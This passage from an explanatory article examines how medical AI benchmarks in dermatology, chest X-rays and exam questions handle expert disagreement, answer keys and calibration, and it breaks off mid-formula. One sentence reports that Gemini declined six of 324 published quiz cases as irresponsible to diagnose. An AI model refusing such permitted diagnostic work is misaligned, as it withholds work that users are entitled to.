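When the "right answer" is a panel's top choice, the guarantee applies only to that choice. The companion method, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, instead samples several answers for each calibration case from the panel's probabilities. In the example above, 12 samples would on average give six haemangiomas, four melanomas and two moles. Suppose a classifier scores these diagnoses 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and every calibration case looks like this one. If the panel's top choice is the answer, a threshold of 0.7 is enough and the list contains only haemangioma, which matches just six of the 12 sampled answers. To include at least 72% of them, the threshold has to drop to 0.2, which adds melanoma to the list and raises the total to ten of the 12.

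*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* reports the same problem in the Google data. When the panel's top choices were used as the answers, with a target of 72%, the lists contained only 62% of answers drawn from the experts' probabilities. Sampling answers from those probabilities instead closed the gap but made the lists longer. The length of a list can show doubt, with one diagnosis for a clear rash and four for an obscure one. But the guarantee is an average over patients, so a model can meet it while doing badly on a rare cancer.

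### Accuracy when the panel splits

A simpler option is to keep the single answer key and report results separately for different groups of cases. In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024), Rikhye, Loh and colleagues did this with 2,500 cases from Stanford Health Care. Three dermatologists ranked the possible diagnoses for each case, and the points system turned their lists into the key. The researchers then compared the key with the diagnoses from a newer version of the Google model and from the Stanford dermatologist who originally assessed each patient.

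On photographs taken in clinics, the model's top-3 accuracy was 82% when all three panel members agreed on the diagnosis and 63% when no two of them did. The Stanford dermatologists' accuracy fell further, from 92% to 62%, so their ten-point lead on the unanimous cases disappeared when all three panel members disagreed. The overall gap of five points on clinic photographs doesn't describe either group of cases well.

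When three panel members each put a different condition first, each condition gets one point, and a second-place mention worth half a point can then decide the answer key. Both the model and the Stanford dermatologists may therefore have lost marks for sensible answers that narrowly missed becoming the key. Such a test has little power to distinguish between them, so it doesn't show that the model is as good as a dermatologist on hard cases. Sampling many keys would at least show how often the right answer changes in these cases.

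Rikhye and colleagues also let the model vary the length of its list, from three diagnoses when its confidence was high to seven when it was low. Its accuracy rose to between 83% and 85%, close to the dermatologists' 81% to 89%. Part of that gain comes from making more guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that longer lists include more irrelevant conditions.

### When exclusion makes a test harder

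Exclusion removed the doubtful cases with lung nodules, but in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) ended up removing many of the clearer ones because of how a dataset stored its labels. They used SCIN, a collection of skin photographs taken by members of the public. Of the 716 available cases that three dermatologists had reviewed, Dolphin and Knowles kept the 318 that all three considered good enough to diagnose.

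They wanted to compare each dermatologist with the other two, but SCIN puts all the diagnoses for a case in one list without recording who made each one. Each dermatologist's entries run from most to least confident, so a rise in confidence marks the start of the next dermatologist's entries. If the confidence ratings are 4, 2, 5, 3, 4, the entries divide into 4 and 2, then 5 and 3, then 4. But if each dermatologist gave one diagnosis with a confidence of 5, the ratings are 5, 5, 5 and this rule can't divide them. The procedure worked for only 78 of the 318 cases. Those 78 had more diagnoses per case and lower average confidence than the 240 excluded cases.

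Dolphin and Knowles then held out each dermatologist in turn and merged the lists of the other two. They compared both the held-out doctor and three inexpensive general-purpose AI models with the merged list. The model and the doctor could offer the same number of diagnoses. The table gives the results when the models saw only the photographs.

| Measure | Held-out dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
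|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis in common with either colleague | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.8% | 55.1% |
| First diagnosis matches the colleagues' merged top choice | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.8% | 17.1% |

An accuracy of 29.1% is low, but a practising dermatologist did no better on these cases, and Dolphin and Knowles expect that both doctors and models would score higher on an easier sample. Comparing doctors with models is more informative than either score alone, although 78 cases are too few to rank a model and a doctor who are less than a point apart. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are also somewhat low because about a tenth of its diagnoses, often more specific than SCIN's categories, matched none of them and were counted as wrong.

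The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were overconfident, and their ratings had almost no relation to how difficult the dermatologists found each case. The selection of cases probably exaggerates the overconfidence, since a model that is equally confident on every case will look worse on a set where agreement is low. The selection is a less convincing explanation for the models' failure to tell easier cases from harder ones, though a set with few easy cases gives them less chance to show that they can.

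### What the sampled keys assume

The results of the sampling method depend on γ, which sets how reliable the experts are assumed to be. In the example with three dermatologists, raising γ from 6 to 12 lifts the annotation certainty from 64% to 72% without any new examination of the patient. Stutz and colleagues leave the choice of γ to the user and recommend reporting results for a range of values.

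The choice of statistical model also affects the results. In the paper's second model, Plackett–Luce, each doctor chooses a first diagnosis with the probabilities in λ, then chooses the next from the remaining conditions. This is closer to how people write a ranked list, and it handles ties better. The two models mostly flagged the same cases as uncertain, with a correlation of 0.9, but their results could differ sharply for a single patient. For the growth that divided six dermatologists, a classifier whose three diagnoses left out melanoma scored 70% under Plackett–Luce and 52% under the points-based model.

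Stutz and colleagues answer that every benchmark with expert labels already relies on a model of expert error. Using the top choice as the answer key means trusting the panel completely, and few researchers state this assumption. This is a good reason to prefer the sampled keys, as long as researchers report the reliability and the model used to generate them.

A more basic limitation is that annotation certainty measures how strongly the panel's lists support one answer, not how strongly the photograph does. Suppose 100 dermatologists all write the same list, with haemangioma first and melanoma second. If the user trusts a panel this large, nearly every sampled answer key will give haemangioma, even though every doctor thought melanoma was possible. The stricter measure, which compares the top two or three diagnoses, partly corrects this. Two dermatologists who informally reviewed some of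 the most disputed cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes by the panel. The sampling method cannot distinguish these causes, so it cannot establish whether a benchmark needs better labels or better photographs.

The method also treats the doctors' lists as independent evidence once λ is fixed. If all three doctors learned the same mistaken rule, the method still counts their agreement as three separate reasons to believe the answer. If no doctor lists the true disease, the points-based model gives it no points and it is never the answer in any sampled key. An AI that correctly identified the disease would score zero on that case under every key.

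*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that experienced dermatologists share errors. The researchers trained five types of neural network on ISIC 2019 and found that all five misclassified the same images far more often than chance would explain. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that every network had classified correctly.

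The dermatologists' majority diagnosis agreed with the key at a kappa of 0.61 on the 80 easier images and 0.08, barely better than chance, on the difficult ones. Their agreement with one another fell less, from 0.456 to 0.275. The last two figures use a different version of kappa, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the dermatologists agreed with each other more than with the key on the difficult images.

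The answer key seems more trustworthy than the dermatologists here. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* traced the source of the label for 254 difficult images and found that tissue examination had confirmed 245. If the six dermatologists had supplied the key, a model that repeated their mistakes would have scored well. Their disagreements would have lowered the annotation certainty of some images, but sampling could not have revealed which of their shared answers were wrong.

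Cino and colleagues consider poor image quality a primary cause of the shared errors. It can explain only some of them, because the dermatologists had trouble with quality in just 18 of the 270 images, and the analysis of the difficult group excluded images they identified as poor. The analysis also excluded answers that expressed uncertainty and images without a majority diagnosis, so the kappa of 0.08 comes from images for which most of the dermatologists gave the same diagnosis.

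A biopsy can expose errors that a whole panel shares, but most rashes are never biopsied. Lionetti and colleagues also note that histopathology achieves only moderate agreement in dermatology, so even an answer key based on biopsies can be uncertain.

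## Chest X-rays: sorting cases by how far radiologists agree

If a test set keeps every radiologist's vote, researchers can decide afterwards how to handle the ambiguous cases. The test set of CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, keeps these votes, and two groups disagree about how to use them. One group wants separate scores for the X-rays on which radiologists agree. The other wants to keep all the X-rays together and score models against the share of radiologists who saw each finding.

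### How CheXpert records doubt

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. To label the training data, a program searched the radiology reports for 14 observations, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and marked each one it found as positive, negative or uncertain.

For the test set, eight radiologists separately examined the X-rays of 500 patients. The majority vote of five is the answer key, and the other three are scored against it for comparison with the model. None of them had the patients' histories or earlier X-rays, so some of their disagreements may reflect reducible uncertainty.

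Each radiologist marked a finding as present, uncertain but likely, uncertain but unlikely, or absent. The researchers counted the first two answers as "yes" and the last two as "no". Five radiologists who all marked an enlarged heart as uncertain but likely were therefore counted as a unanimous "yes", just like five who all marked it as present.

Irvin and colleagues also compared ways of using the uncertain labels in training. For enlarged hearts, a model trained without them had an AUC of 0.828, and one trained with "uncertain" as a third class had an AUC of 0.854. Most of the uncertain cases were borderline, with descriptions such as "minimal cardiac enlargement", so ignoring them deprived the model of difficult examples. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, counting "uncertain" as positive worked best, perhaps because radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" usually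 think it is there. Leaving out uncertain cases did little harm when training models on lung nodules, but that evidently does not hold for every finding.

### Why experts score badly on split cases

Aparna Elangovan and colleagues, in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, give a mathematical argument for setting ambiguous cases apart. Let p be the share of the panel that chose the majority answer, so p is 0.6 when five radiologists split three to two. Their main assumption is that another radiologist with similar training would also choose the majority answer with probability p. On a set of X-rays where the panel always split three to two, that radiologist's expected accuracy is 60%.

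The actual score will vary by luck. If the answers are independent, the chance of getting at least r of N X-rays right is

P(score ≥ r) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = r to k = N.

Each term is the chance of getting exactly k right, and C(N, k) counts the ways to choose which k they are. For 100 X-rays the formula gives these results:

| Chance of matching the majority on each X-ray | Chance of at least 50 right | Chance of at least 80 right |
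|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a coin toss) | 0.54 | 0.0000000006 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.00002 |
| 0.9 | almost 1 | 0.99 |

A good radiologist will almost never score 80% on X-rays that split the panel three to two, but will nearly always do so on X-rays where nine in ten radiologists agree. The radiologist can expect to beat a coin toss by 10 points on the split X-rays and by 40 on the others. A benchmark made up mostly of split cases can therefore make a poor model look like an expert.

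Elangovan and colleagues report many of their results as F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are right, and recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of positive cases that the model finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model correctly flags eight of ten enlarged hearts and wrongly flags eight normal ones, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is about 0.62. F1 does not count the normal hearts that the model correctly labels normal.

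### Results for enlarged hearts

The researchers showed the 500 patients' X-rays to GPT-5.1 and three versions of Google's Gemini, and asked whether each patient had a given condition. The three comparison radiologists performed roughly as the theory predicts. Their accuracy, averaged over the findings, was 63% when the panel split three to two and 95% when it was unanimous.

The table compares the radiologists with Gemini 3 on cardiomegaly, the medical name for an enlarged heart.

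| Panel vote | X-rays | Enlarged, by majority | Gemini 3 F1 | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3 accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 142 | 72 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 63% | 66% |
| 4 to 1 | 196 | 73 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 72% | 79% |
| Unanimous | 162 | 6 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 91% | 98% |
| All | 500 | 151 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 75% | 81% |

On the X-rays where all five panel members agreed, Gemini 3's F1 score is 0.35 below the radiologists'. Over all 500 X-rays the gap is only 0.02, so the overall score alone would suggest expert performance.

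That comparison is less dramatic than it seems because the unanimous group contains only six enlarged hearts. Gemini 3 found four of them and wrongly flagged about 13 other hearts as enlarged. The accuracy gap between it and the radiologists is seven points on the unanimous X-rays and six points overall, so separating the groups reveals little.

The large gap in F1 comes mainly from the rarity of enlarged hearts in this group. If a share m of the cases is positive and the reader is equally accurate on positive and negative cases, the paper's formula for expected F1 is

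F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p).

When 3.7% of hearts are enlarged, as in the unanimous group, accuracies of 98% and 91% correspond to F1 scores of about 0.78 and 0.43. If half the hearts were enlarged, the same accuracies would give F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.91.

Results from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, support the argument better. On the X-rays that split the panel three to two, it called about 130 of the 142 hearts enlarged, yet its F1 score was 0.69, higher than the radiologists' 0.64. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 0.67. On the unanimous X-rays, Gemini 2.5 Pro called about 84 of 162 hearts enlarged, while the panel found only six. Its accuracy was 52%, and the radiologists' was 98%. A benchmark with only split cases would have made the model look as good as a radiologist.

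Sometimes a model's weakness is clear from its overall score. Gemini 3 was 72% accurate at spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, compared with 93% for the radiologists. Restricting the test to X-rays on which radiologists were unanimous widened the gap from 21 to 26 points but did not change the conclusion.

### The mammography check

Elangovan and colleagues also applied their method to published results from 201,079 women in Germany's breast screening programme. When the radiologists who read a woman's mammogram disagreed, an AI system had an F1 score of 0.39, compared with 0.48 for a simulated human reader. The gap was much wider when the radiologists agreed, with the AI at 0.11 and the simulated reader at 1.00.

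These figures are weak evidence about the AI. The simulated human took its answers from the same readings as the answer key, so it had to score 1.00 wherever the readers agreed. The comparison with CheXpert's three separate radiologists is much fairer.

The AI in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) was also designed to label an examination only when its prediction is confident and to leave the rest to radiologists. In this group it tagged 53.3% of examinations as normal, flagged 1.6% as highly suspicious and made no confident prediction on the remaining 45%.

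*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* gives the AI's overall accuracy as 56%. This is possible only if every examination without a confident prediction counts as a "suspicious" answer. Only 4.5% of the women are positive in the answer key, so the AI's accuracy would be at least 94% if its only positive answers were the 1.6% it flagged. The analysis therefore counted most of the system's referrals as false alarms.

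The AI looks much better when judged against confirmed diagnoses. In this group, screening led to 1,202 diagnoses of breast cancer, and the AI had tagged only 25 of the corresponding examinations as normal. The count leaves out any cancers that the radiologists missed, because those women had no biopsy.

### Agreement is not a ceiling

The formula for expected accuracy describes a radiologist who votes at random in proportion to the panel's votes, and it does not limit what a model can score. A model that always picked the panel's majority answer would score 100%, even on X-rays where the panel split three to two. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to make the same point in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*.

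In that paper, models had an F1 of 67% and humans 57%. Elangovan and colleagues reply that the models' lead could be luck, because with p at 0.6 and 100 cases, scores between 50% and 70% occur 97% of the time. This is a fair warning about a single small test, but the calculation assumes that the model's answers are also random, in proportion to the panel's votes, which is the point in dispute.

A small panel does make very high scores unlikely on split cases, but for a different reason. Its majority may differ from the majority of all radiologists. Suppose 60% of all radiologists would call a certain heart enlarged. A model that always gives this majority view will match the majority of a randomly chosen five-member panel only 68% of the time, and a randomly chosen radiologist will match the panel's majority 54% of the time. With a panel of 101, the figures would be about 98% and 60%. A larger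 panel therefore makes it easier to distinguish between a typical radiologist and a model that has learned the majority view.

CheXpert has one possible example of a model beating the radiologists on split cases. The panel split three to two on whether 76 X-rays showed oedema, or fluid in the lungs. Gemini 3 was 75% accurate on these X-rays, while the radiologists averaged 60%. With about a dozen findings and four models, one lead of this size could be chance. Still, disagreement among the experts is not enough reason to dismiss every such lead as an illusion.

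### Reporting results by agreement

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* recommends stratifying results by expert agreement whenever a score falls below about 80%. It advises researchers to report the number of cases at each level of agreement, the share that are positive and the number of experts who labelled each case. Good performance is more convincing when it comes from many high-agreement cases and when more experts labelled each one.

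Sorting cases by agreement keeps the ambiguous ones in the benchmark, unlike deleting indeterminate lung nodules. Readers can see both results and decide how much weight to give each. Google's dermatology researchers similarly reported accuracy by level of agreement, and the approach also suits tests of advice on how urgently a patient needs care.

The 80% threshold is only a rule of thumb. The paper justifies it by saying that coin tosses would have a 2% chance of scoring at least 80% on 30 yes-or-no cases, but the formula above gives less than 0.1% (2% is about right for 15 cases). A more serious problem is that a model can miss most cases of a rare finding and still have high accuracy. Gemini 3 was 98% accurate on fractures but found only one of the five in the test set, and a program that always answered "no" would have been 99% accurate. Stratified reporting is therefore worthwhile above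 the threshold too.

Stratification also needs a large test set, because results for small groups of cases are unreliable. Of CheXpert's 500 X-rays, the panel split three to two on only three for pneumothorax (air around the lung) and ten for fractures.

A newer benchmark publishes the level of agreement but leaves out many of the disputed cases. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) had language models extract findings from radiology reports for 1,000 X-rays. Three radiologists then examined each X-ray and chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree" for the suggested findings. At least two chose "Agree All" for 381 X-rays, and the researchers kept 200 of these, favouring rarer findings and patients with several findings.

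Users of this benchmark can compare X-rays on which all three radiologists chose "Agree All" with those on which only two did, but they cannot test a model on the 619 X-rays that failed the threshold. Some of those were probably not ambiguous, since three radiologists may have agreed that the suggested list was wrong. "Agree Mostly" was meant to cover subtle or equivocal findings, but the radiologists used it inconsistently, so the researchers merged it with "Disagree". The ratings therefore do not separate ambiguous X-rays from badly labelled ones.

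Wei and colleagues argue that difficult cases better reveal a model's limitations, but their selection rule removed many of the cases most likely to expose them.

### Scoring against the vote shares

Lionetti and colleagues keep every X-ray in one test and score models against the vote shares of all eight CheXpert radiologists.

One of their two measures is soft AUROC, a version of the AUC used for lung nodules. Rank the X-rays from the model's highest score to its lowest, and let pᵢ be the share of radiologists who see the finding in X-ray i. Then

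soft AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − pᵢ) pⱼ / (n⁺ n⁻), counting only pairs in which X-ray j ranks above X-ray i.

Here n⁺ is the sum of the "yes" shares and n⁻ is the sum of the "no" shares. If every vote is unanimous, the formula gives the ordinary AUC.

Suppose two models estimate the probability of pneumonia in four X-rays that five radiologists have read.

| X-ray | Radiologists who see pneumonia | Model A | Model B |
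|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 60% | 30% |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | 10% | 10% |

By majority vote, X-rays 1 and 2 are positive. Model B ranks both above the two negative ones, so its ordinary AUC is 1.00. Model A ranks X-ray 3 above X-ray 2, so it orders three of the four positive–negative pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.75.

Soft AUROC multiplies each X-ray's "no" share by the total "yes" share of the X-rays ranked above it, then adds the results and divides by n⁺ × n⁻. Model A's order is 1, 3, 2, 4. X-ray 3 contributes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, X-ray 2 contributes 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56, and X-ray 4 contributes 1 × 2 = 2. The total is 3.16. Both n⁺ and n⁻ are 2, so the score is 3.16 / 4 = 0.79.

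Model B's order is 2, 1, 3, 4, and the same calculation gives 2.96 / 4 = 0.74. Model A is now ahead because it only swapped two X-rays that differ by a single vote, while Model B ranked a disputed X-ray above a unanimous one. Even the best possible order would score only 0.84, because the radiologists disagree about X-rays 2 and 3. A soft score is therefore useful for comparing models on the same X-rays, but it should not be read as a grade out of one.

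The other measure, soft average precision, uses the same ranked list. For each X-ray, it takes the average "yes" share of that X-ray and all those ranked above it. It then averages these figures, giving more weight to X-rays with more "yes" votes. Model A scores 0.84 and Model B scores 0.71. Ordinary average precision, calculated with majority labels, gives Model A 0.83 and Model B 1.00, so the order reverses here too.

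### How the rankings changed

Lionetti and colleagues rescored ten models from a public CheXpert leaderboard. For enlarged hearts, the model ranked first on ordinary AUROC fell to sixth on soft AUROC, and the model ranked fourth rose to first. First place also changed for atelectasis, but not for the other three findings. All ten models' scores for enlarged hearts were within 0.02 of one another on both measures, so small differences in the X-rays or the votes could have changed either order.

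The evidence that rankings become more stable under resampled votes is much stronger for soft average precision than for soft AUROC. The researchers tested this on simpler models they had trained themselves, using nine tasks from three image collections. Rankings were significantly more stable with soft average precision in eight tasks, but with soft AUROC in only three, none of them from CheXpert.

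The paper also measures how closely the ordinary and soft scores correlate, using R², where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Its text gives an AUROC R² of 0.465 for pneumothorax in CheXpert, but its table gives that figure for VinDr, another chest X-ray dataset, and 0.916 for CheXpert. The individual model scores confirm that the table is right.

Neither figure is very informative, since each comes from only four models. Also, only nine of the 500 CheXpert cases in the five-radiologist key are positive for pneumothorax. The four models' ordinary AUROCs for it ranged from 0.145, far worse than chance, to 0.760.

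### Confidence remains untested

Measuring accuracy separately for each level of radiologist agreement can reveal a model that fails on clear X-rays, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. But accuracy does not measure confidence, so it cannot show whether the model was less confident about the disputed ones. The models in the CheXpert experiment answered yes-or-no questions, so there was no stated confidence to score.

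The soft measures can show when a model ranks disputed X-rays above unanimous ones, but they use only the order of its probabilities. If Model A's four estimates rose from 90%, 60%, 50% and 10% to 99%, 98%, 97% and 96%, its soft AUROC would still be 0.79, although it would now assign a 96% probability of pneumonia to an X-ray in which no radiologist saw it. Lionetti and colleagues acknowledge that recalibrating a model's probabilities without changing their order leaves these scores the same.

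Irvin and colleagues scored their model's probabilities using a version of the Brier score, but they compared them with the radiologists' majority answer, which rewards the model for certainty even on X-rays where the radiologists disagreed.

None of these measures can detect doubt that the whole panel shared. If all five radiologists marked an enlarged heart as "uncertain but likely", the X-ray counts as unanimous, with a "yes" share of 100%. A model's 70% confidence might match the evidence, but a Brier score based on either the majority answer or the vote share would penalise it. To avoid this, a benchmark would have to keep the radiologists' original four-point marks as well as their votes.

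## Exam questions and solved cases: choosing cases whose answer is known

Many benchmarks for language models contain little ambiguity from the start, so their designers have few cases to delete. Some consist of exam questions, which examiners write to have one best answer. Others use published case reports, which usually end in a diagnosis because journals have less reason to publish unsolved cases. Readers could count the lung nodule cases that researchers dropped, but nobody knows how many patients with uncertain diagnoses never became an exam question or a case report.

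### Questions with one best answer

An exam has to be fair to candidates, so its writers try to give enough detail to make one option clearly better than the rest. If they fail, they can withdraw the question. Each paper of the MIR, the Spanish residency exam, has ten reserve questions to replace any that the examining commission annuls. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested language models on this exam and left out the annulled questions.

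Even exam questions with official answers leave some disagreement. In physicians' published commentaries on 123 questions, the physician's answer differed from the official key on 15. The researchers dropped those 15 from their analysis of the models' reasoning. A few of the differences may be clerical errors, because the study's two sources for the official answers also conflicted on 43 questions, 30 of them from a single year.

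MedQA, the set of US-style licensing questions, has similar problems. In 2024, clinicians rechecked it for Google's Med-Gemini team, which was adapting Gemini models to medicine. They judged about 7.4% of the questions unfit for testing because information was missing, the answer key was wrong or several answers were defensible. The wrong keys are plain mistakes, but the other flagged questions resemble real consultations. A benchmark that tests for appropriate doubt could keep them if its key accepted more than one answer or a request for more information.

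Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a model from OpenEvidence, which makes AI tools for clinicians, scored the first 100% on MedQA in September 2026. If the test used the original questions and key, the model matched the key even where the clinicians had found fault with it. Medical knowledge alone would not be enough for that, because if just ten questions had two equally good answers, a model that could not tell which ones the examiners preferred would match all ten about once in a thousand attempts. Some of the last few points on MedQA may therefore come from familiarity with the examiners' preferences or with the questions themselves.

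### Cases that ended in a diagnosis

Microsoft's study, published in *Science* in October 2026, used a more realistic test. Its system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors who debate what to do next. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system scored 83% on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that physicians without references scored 22% on the journal cases, and notes the objection that specialists or teams would normally handle such patients.

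In the benchmark, SDBench, a doctor or AI system starts with a short summary of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or system requests. The doctor or system then commits to one final diagnosis. Another model compares it with the reference diagnosis on a scale from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

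*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, used 304 consecutive cases from the journal's clinicopathological conferences, in which experts reason through a difficult case. Because the cases were consecutive, Microsoft did not pick out the clear ones. But the journal had already selected them, and the judge needs a published diagnosis to mark answers against, so unsolved cases could not be included. None of the patients was healthy or had a benign syndrome, and the researchers acknowledge that they therefore could not measure false positives.

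The emergency cases are probably closer to ordinary practice. In *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe the benchmark's second source as de-identified hospital records that resemble discharge summaries. Doctors often discharge patients without a firm explanation, but SDBench scores every case against a reference diagnosis. A case of unexplained chest pain would have to be excluded or included with "chest pain" as the reference diagnosis.

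The gatekeeper may remove further ambiguity. If a doctor orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case. In the 2025 version, it had access to the final diagnosis when it did this. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that revealed the diagnosis. But real test results are sometimes misleading or inconclusive, and invented results that fit the known diagnosis will probably be so less often.

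The marking also discourages doubt. Under the 2025 rules, an answer that adds an unrelated diagnosis to the correct one scores 3, which counts as wrong. A doctor who has narrowed the case to two unrelated diseases will therefore fail by naming both, but has an even chance of passing by picking one at random. Other tests of this kind have also penalized refusals to answer. In *Diagnostic performances of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Pro*, a study of published quiz cases, Gemini declined six of 324 cases on the grounds that a diagnosis would be irresponsible, and the researchers marked all six as wrong.

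SDBench tests how well a system handles reducible uncertainty, which exam questions rarely do. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. An ordinary language model treated antibiotic toxicity as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitiser first and confirmed the correct diagnosis for $795.

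SDBench scores the diagnosis and the cost of the tests, but not the probabilities that the system assigns to its diagnoses. As Nori and colleagues describe it, MAI-DxO keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities, and commits to a diagnosis when its certainty passes a threshold. A hospital would want to know whether the system was unsure about the 17% of journal cases it got wrong, because a specialist could then have checked them.

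Solved cases could supply that information. Each was uncertain at first, and what doctors learned later is usually a better reference standard than a vote. A benchmark could require probabilities after the opening summary and after each test, then score each set against the final diagnosis with a Brier score. But journal editors favor cases with surprising diagnoses. A doctor who gives a common disease an 80% chance on the early findings may be right about 80% of such patients in a clinic, yet look badly overconfident on cases chosen because the obvious answer was wrong.

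### Marking a list of possibilities

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, directly examined the early stage of a case, when the diagnosis is still uncertain. They gave 21 models 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in steps and at each step had to select every correct option from a list, first for the differential diagnosis, then for tests, the final diagnosis and treatment.

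Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reported in its press release *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the information. All of them failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. The paper's wording is slightly more cautious, with a failure rate "often exceeding 0.80".

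An answer counted as a "failure" unless it included all the correct conditions and none of the incorrect ones. A model that judges each of ten possible conditions correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right in about 20% of cases (0.85¹⁰) and fail the other 80%. A final diagnosis is usually one condition, which makes a perfect answer much easier.

The models did better on the study's own accuracy measure, which evidently allows partial credit, since their overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%. In a regression on that measure, they still scored substantially lower on questions about the differential than on questions about the final diagnosis, by about 21 points. The group's earlier study, *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, measured the share of correct responses and also found ChatGPT best at final diagnoses (76.9%)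 and worst at differentials. The weakness is therefore probably real, but "more than 80% failure" makes it sound as though the models' lists were mostly wrong.

Rao and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that language models settle on a single answer too early. The failure rate cannot establish this, because a list fails whether it has one condition too many or one too few. A model that was too cautious to rule anything out would score as badly as one that settled on an answer too early.

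The answer key is also less certain than it appears, because the experts who wrote each case decided which conditions were plausible enough to include. Other doctors might choose differently, as the dermatologists did with skin photographs. The researchers also left the models' optional reasoning settings off, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

### Calibration on exam questions

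Exam questions are convenient for measuring calibration because there are thousands of them and each has an answer key. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions at medical-student level. A second prompt then showed each model its answer and asked how certain it was, from 0 to 100. The table gives the expected calibration error.

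| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. Only 0.003 separated it from third place in calibration, so its larger gap from the two best-calibrated models is more informative than its rank. Accuracy alone would not have revealed that gap. Gemini was slightly more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its calibration error was about 50% larger.

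The calibration errors are probably a little too high for every model, because Boie and colleagues calculated them separately for each specialty and then averaged them. With only 100 questions, chance alone produces some error. A perfectly calibrated model that always stated 90% confidence would show an average error of about 0.02.

Calibration also varied by subject. The average error across the models was 0.041 for skin diseases and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. The researchers suggest that the answers in preventive medicine may be more ambiguous, but they did not test this. If they are right, some of the apparent overconfidence comes from ambiguity in the answer key.

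The Spanish study used smaller models that a hospital could run on its own hardware, and found much worse calibration. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues gave four such models 1,552 questions from eight years of the MIR. They measured confidence by the probability each model assigned to each option number as the first word of its reply, rather than by asking the model how confident it was.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Accuracy on the least confident tenth |
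|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 75.8% | 99% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.6% | 97% | 44.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.5% | 94% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 91% | 30.3% |

The models' confidence was far too high, but it still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the three larger models were more confident in the right one about 80% of the time. A hospital could rank answers by confidence to decide which ones a doctor should check.

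The exam's scoring gave the models no reason to use it. The MIR awards three points for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a blank. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1,

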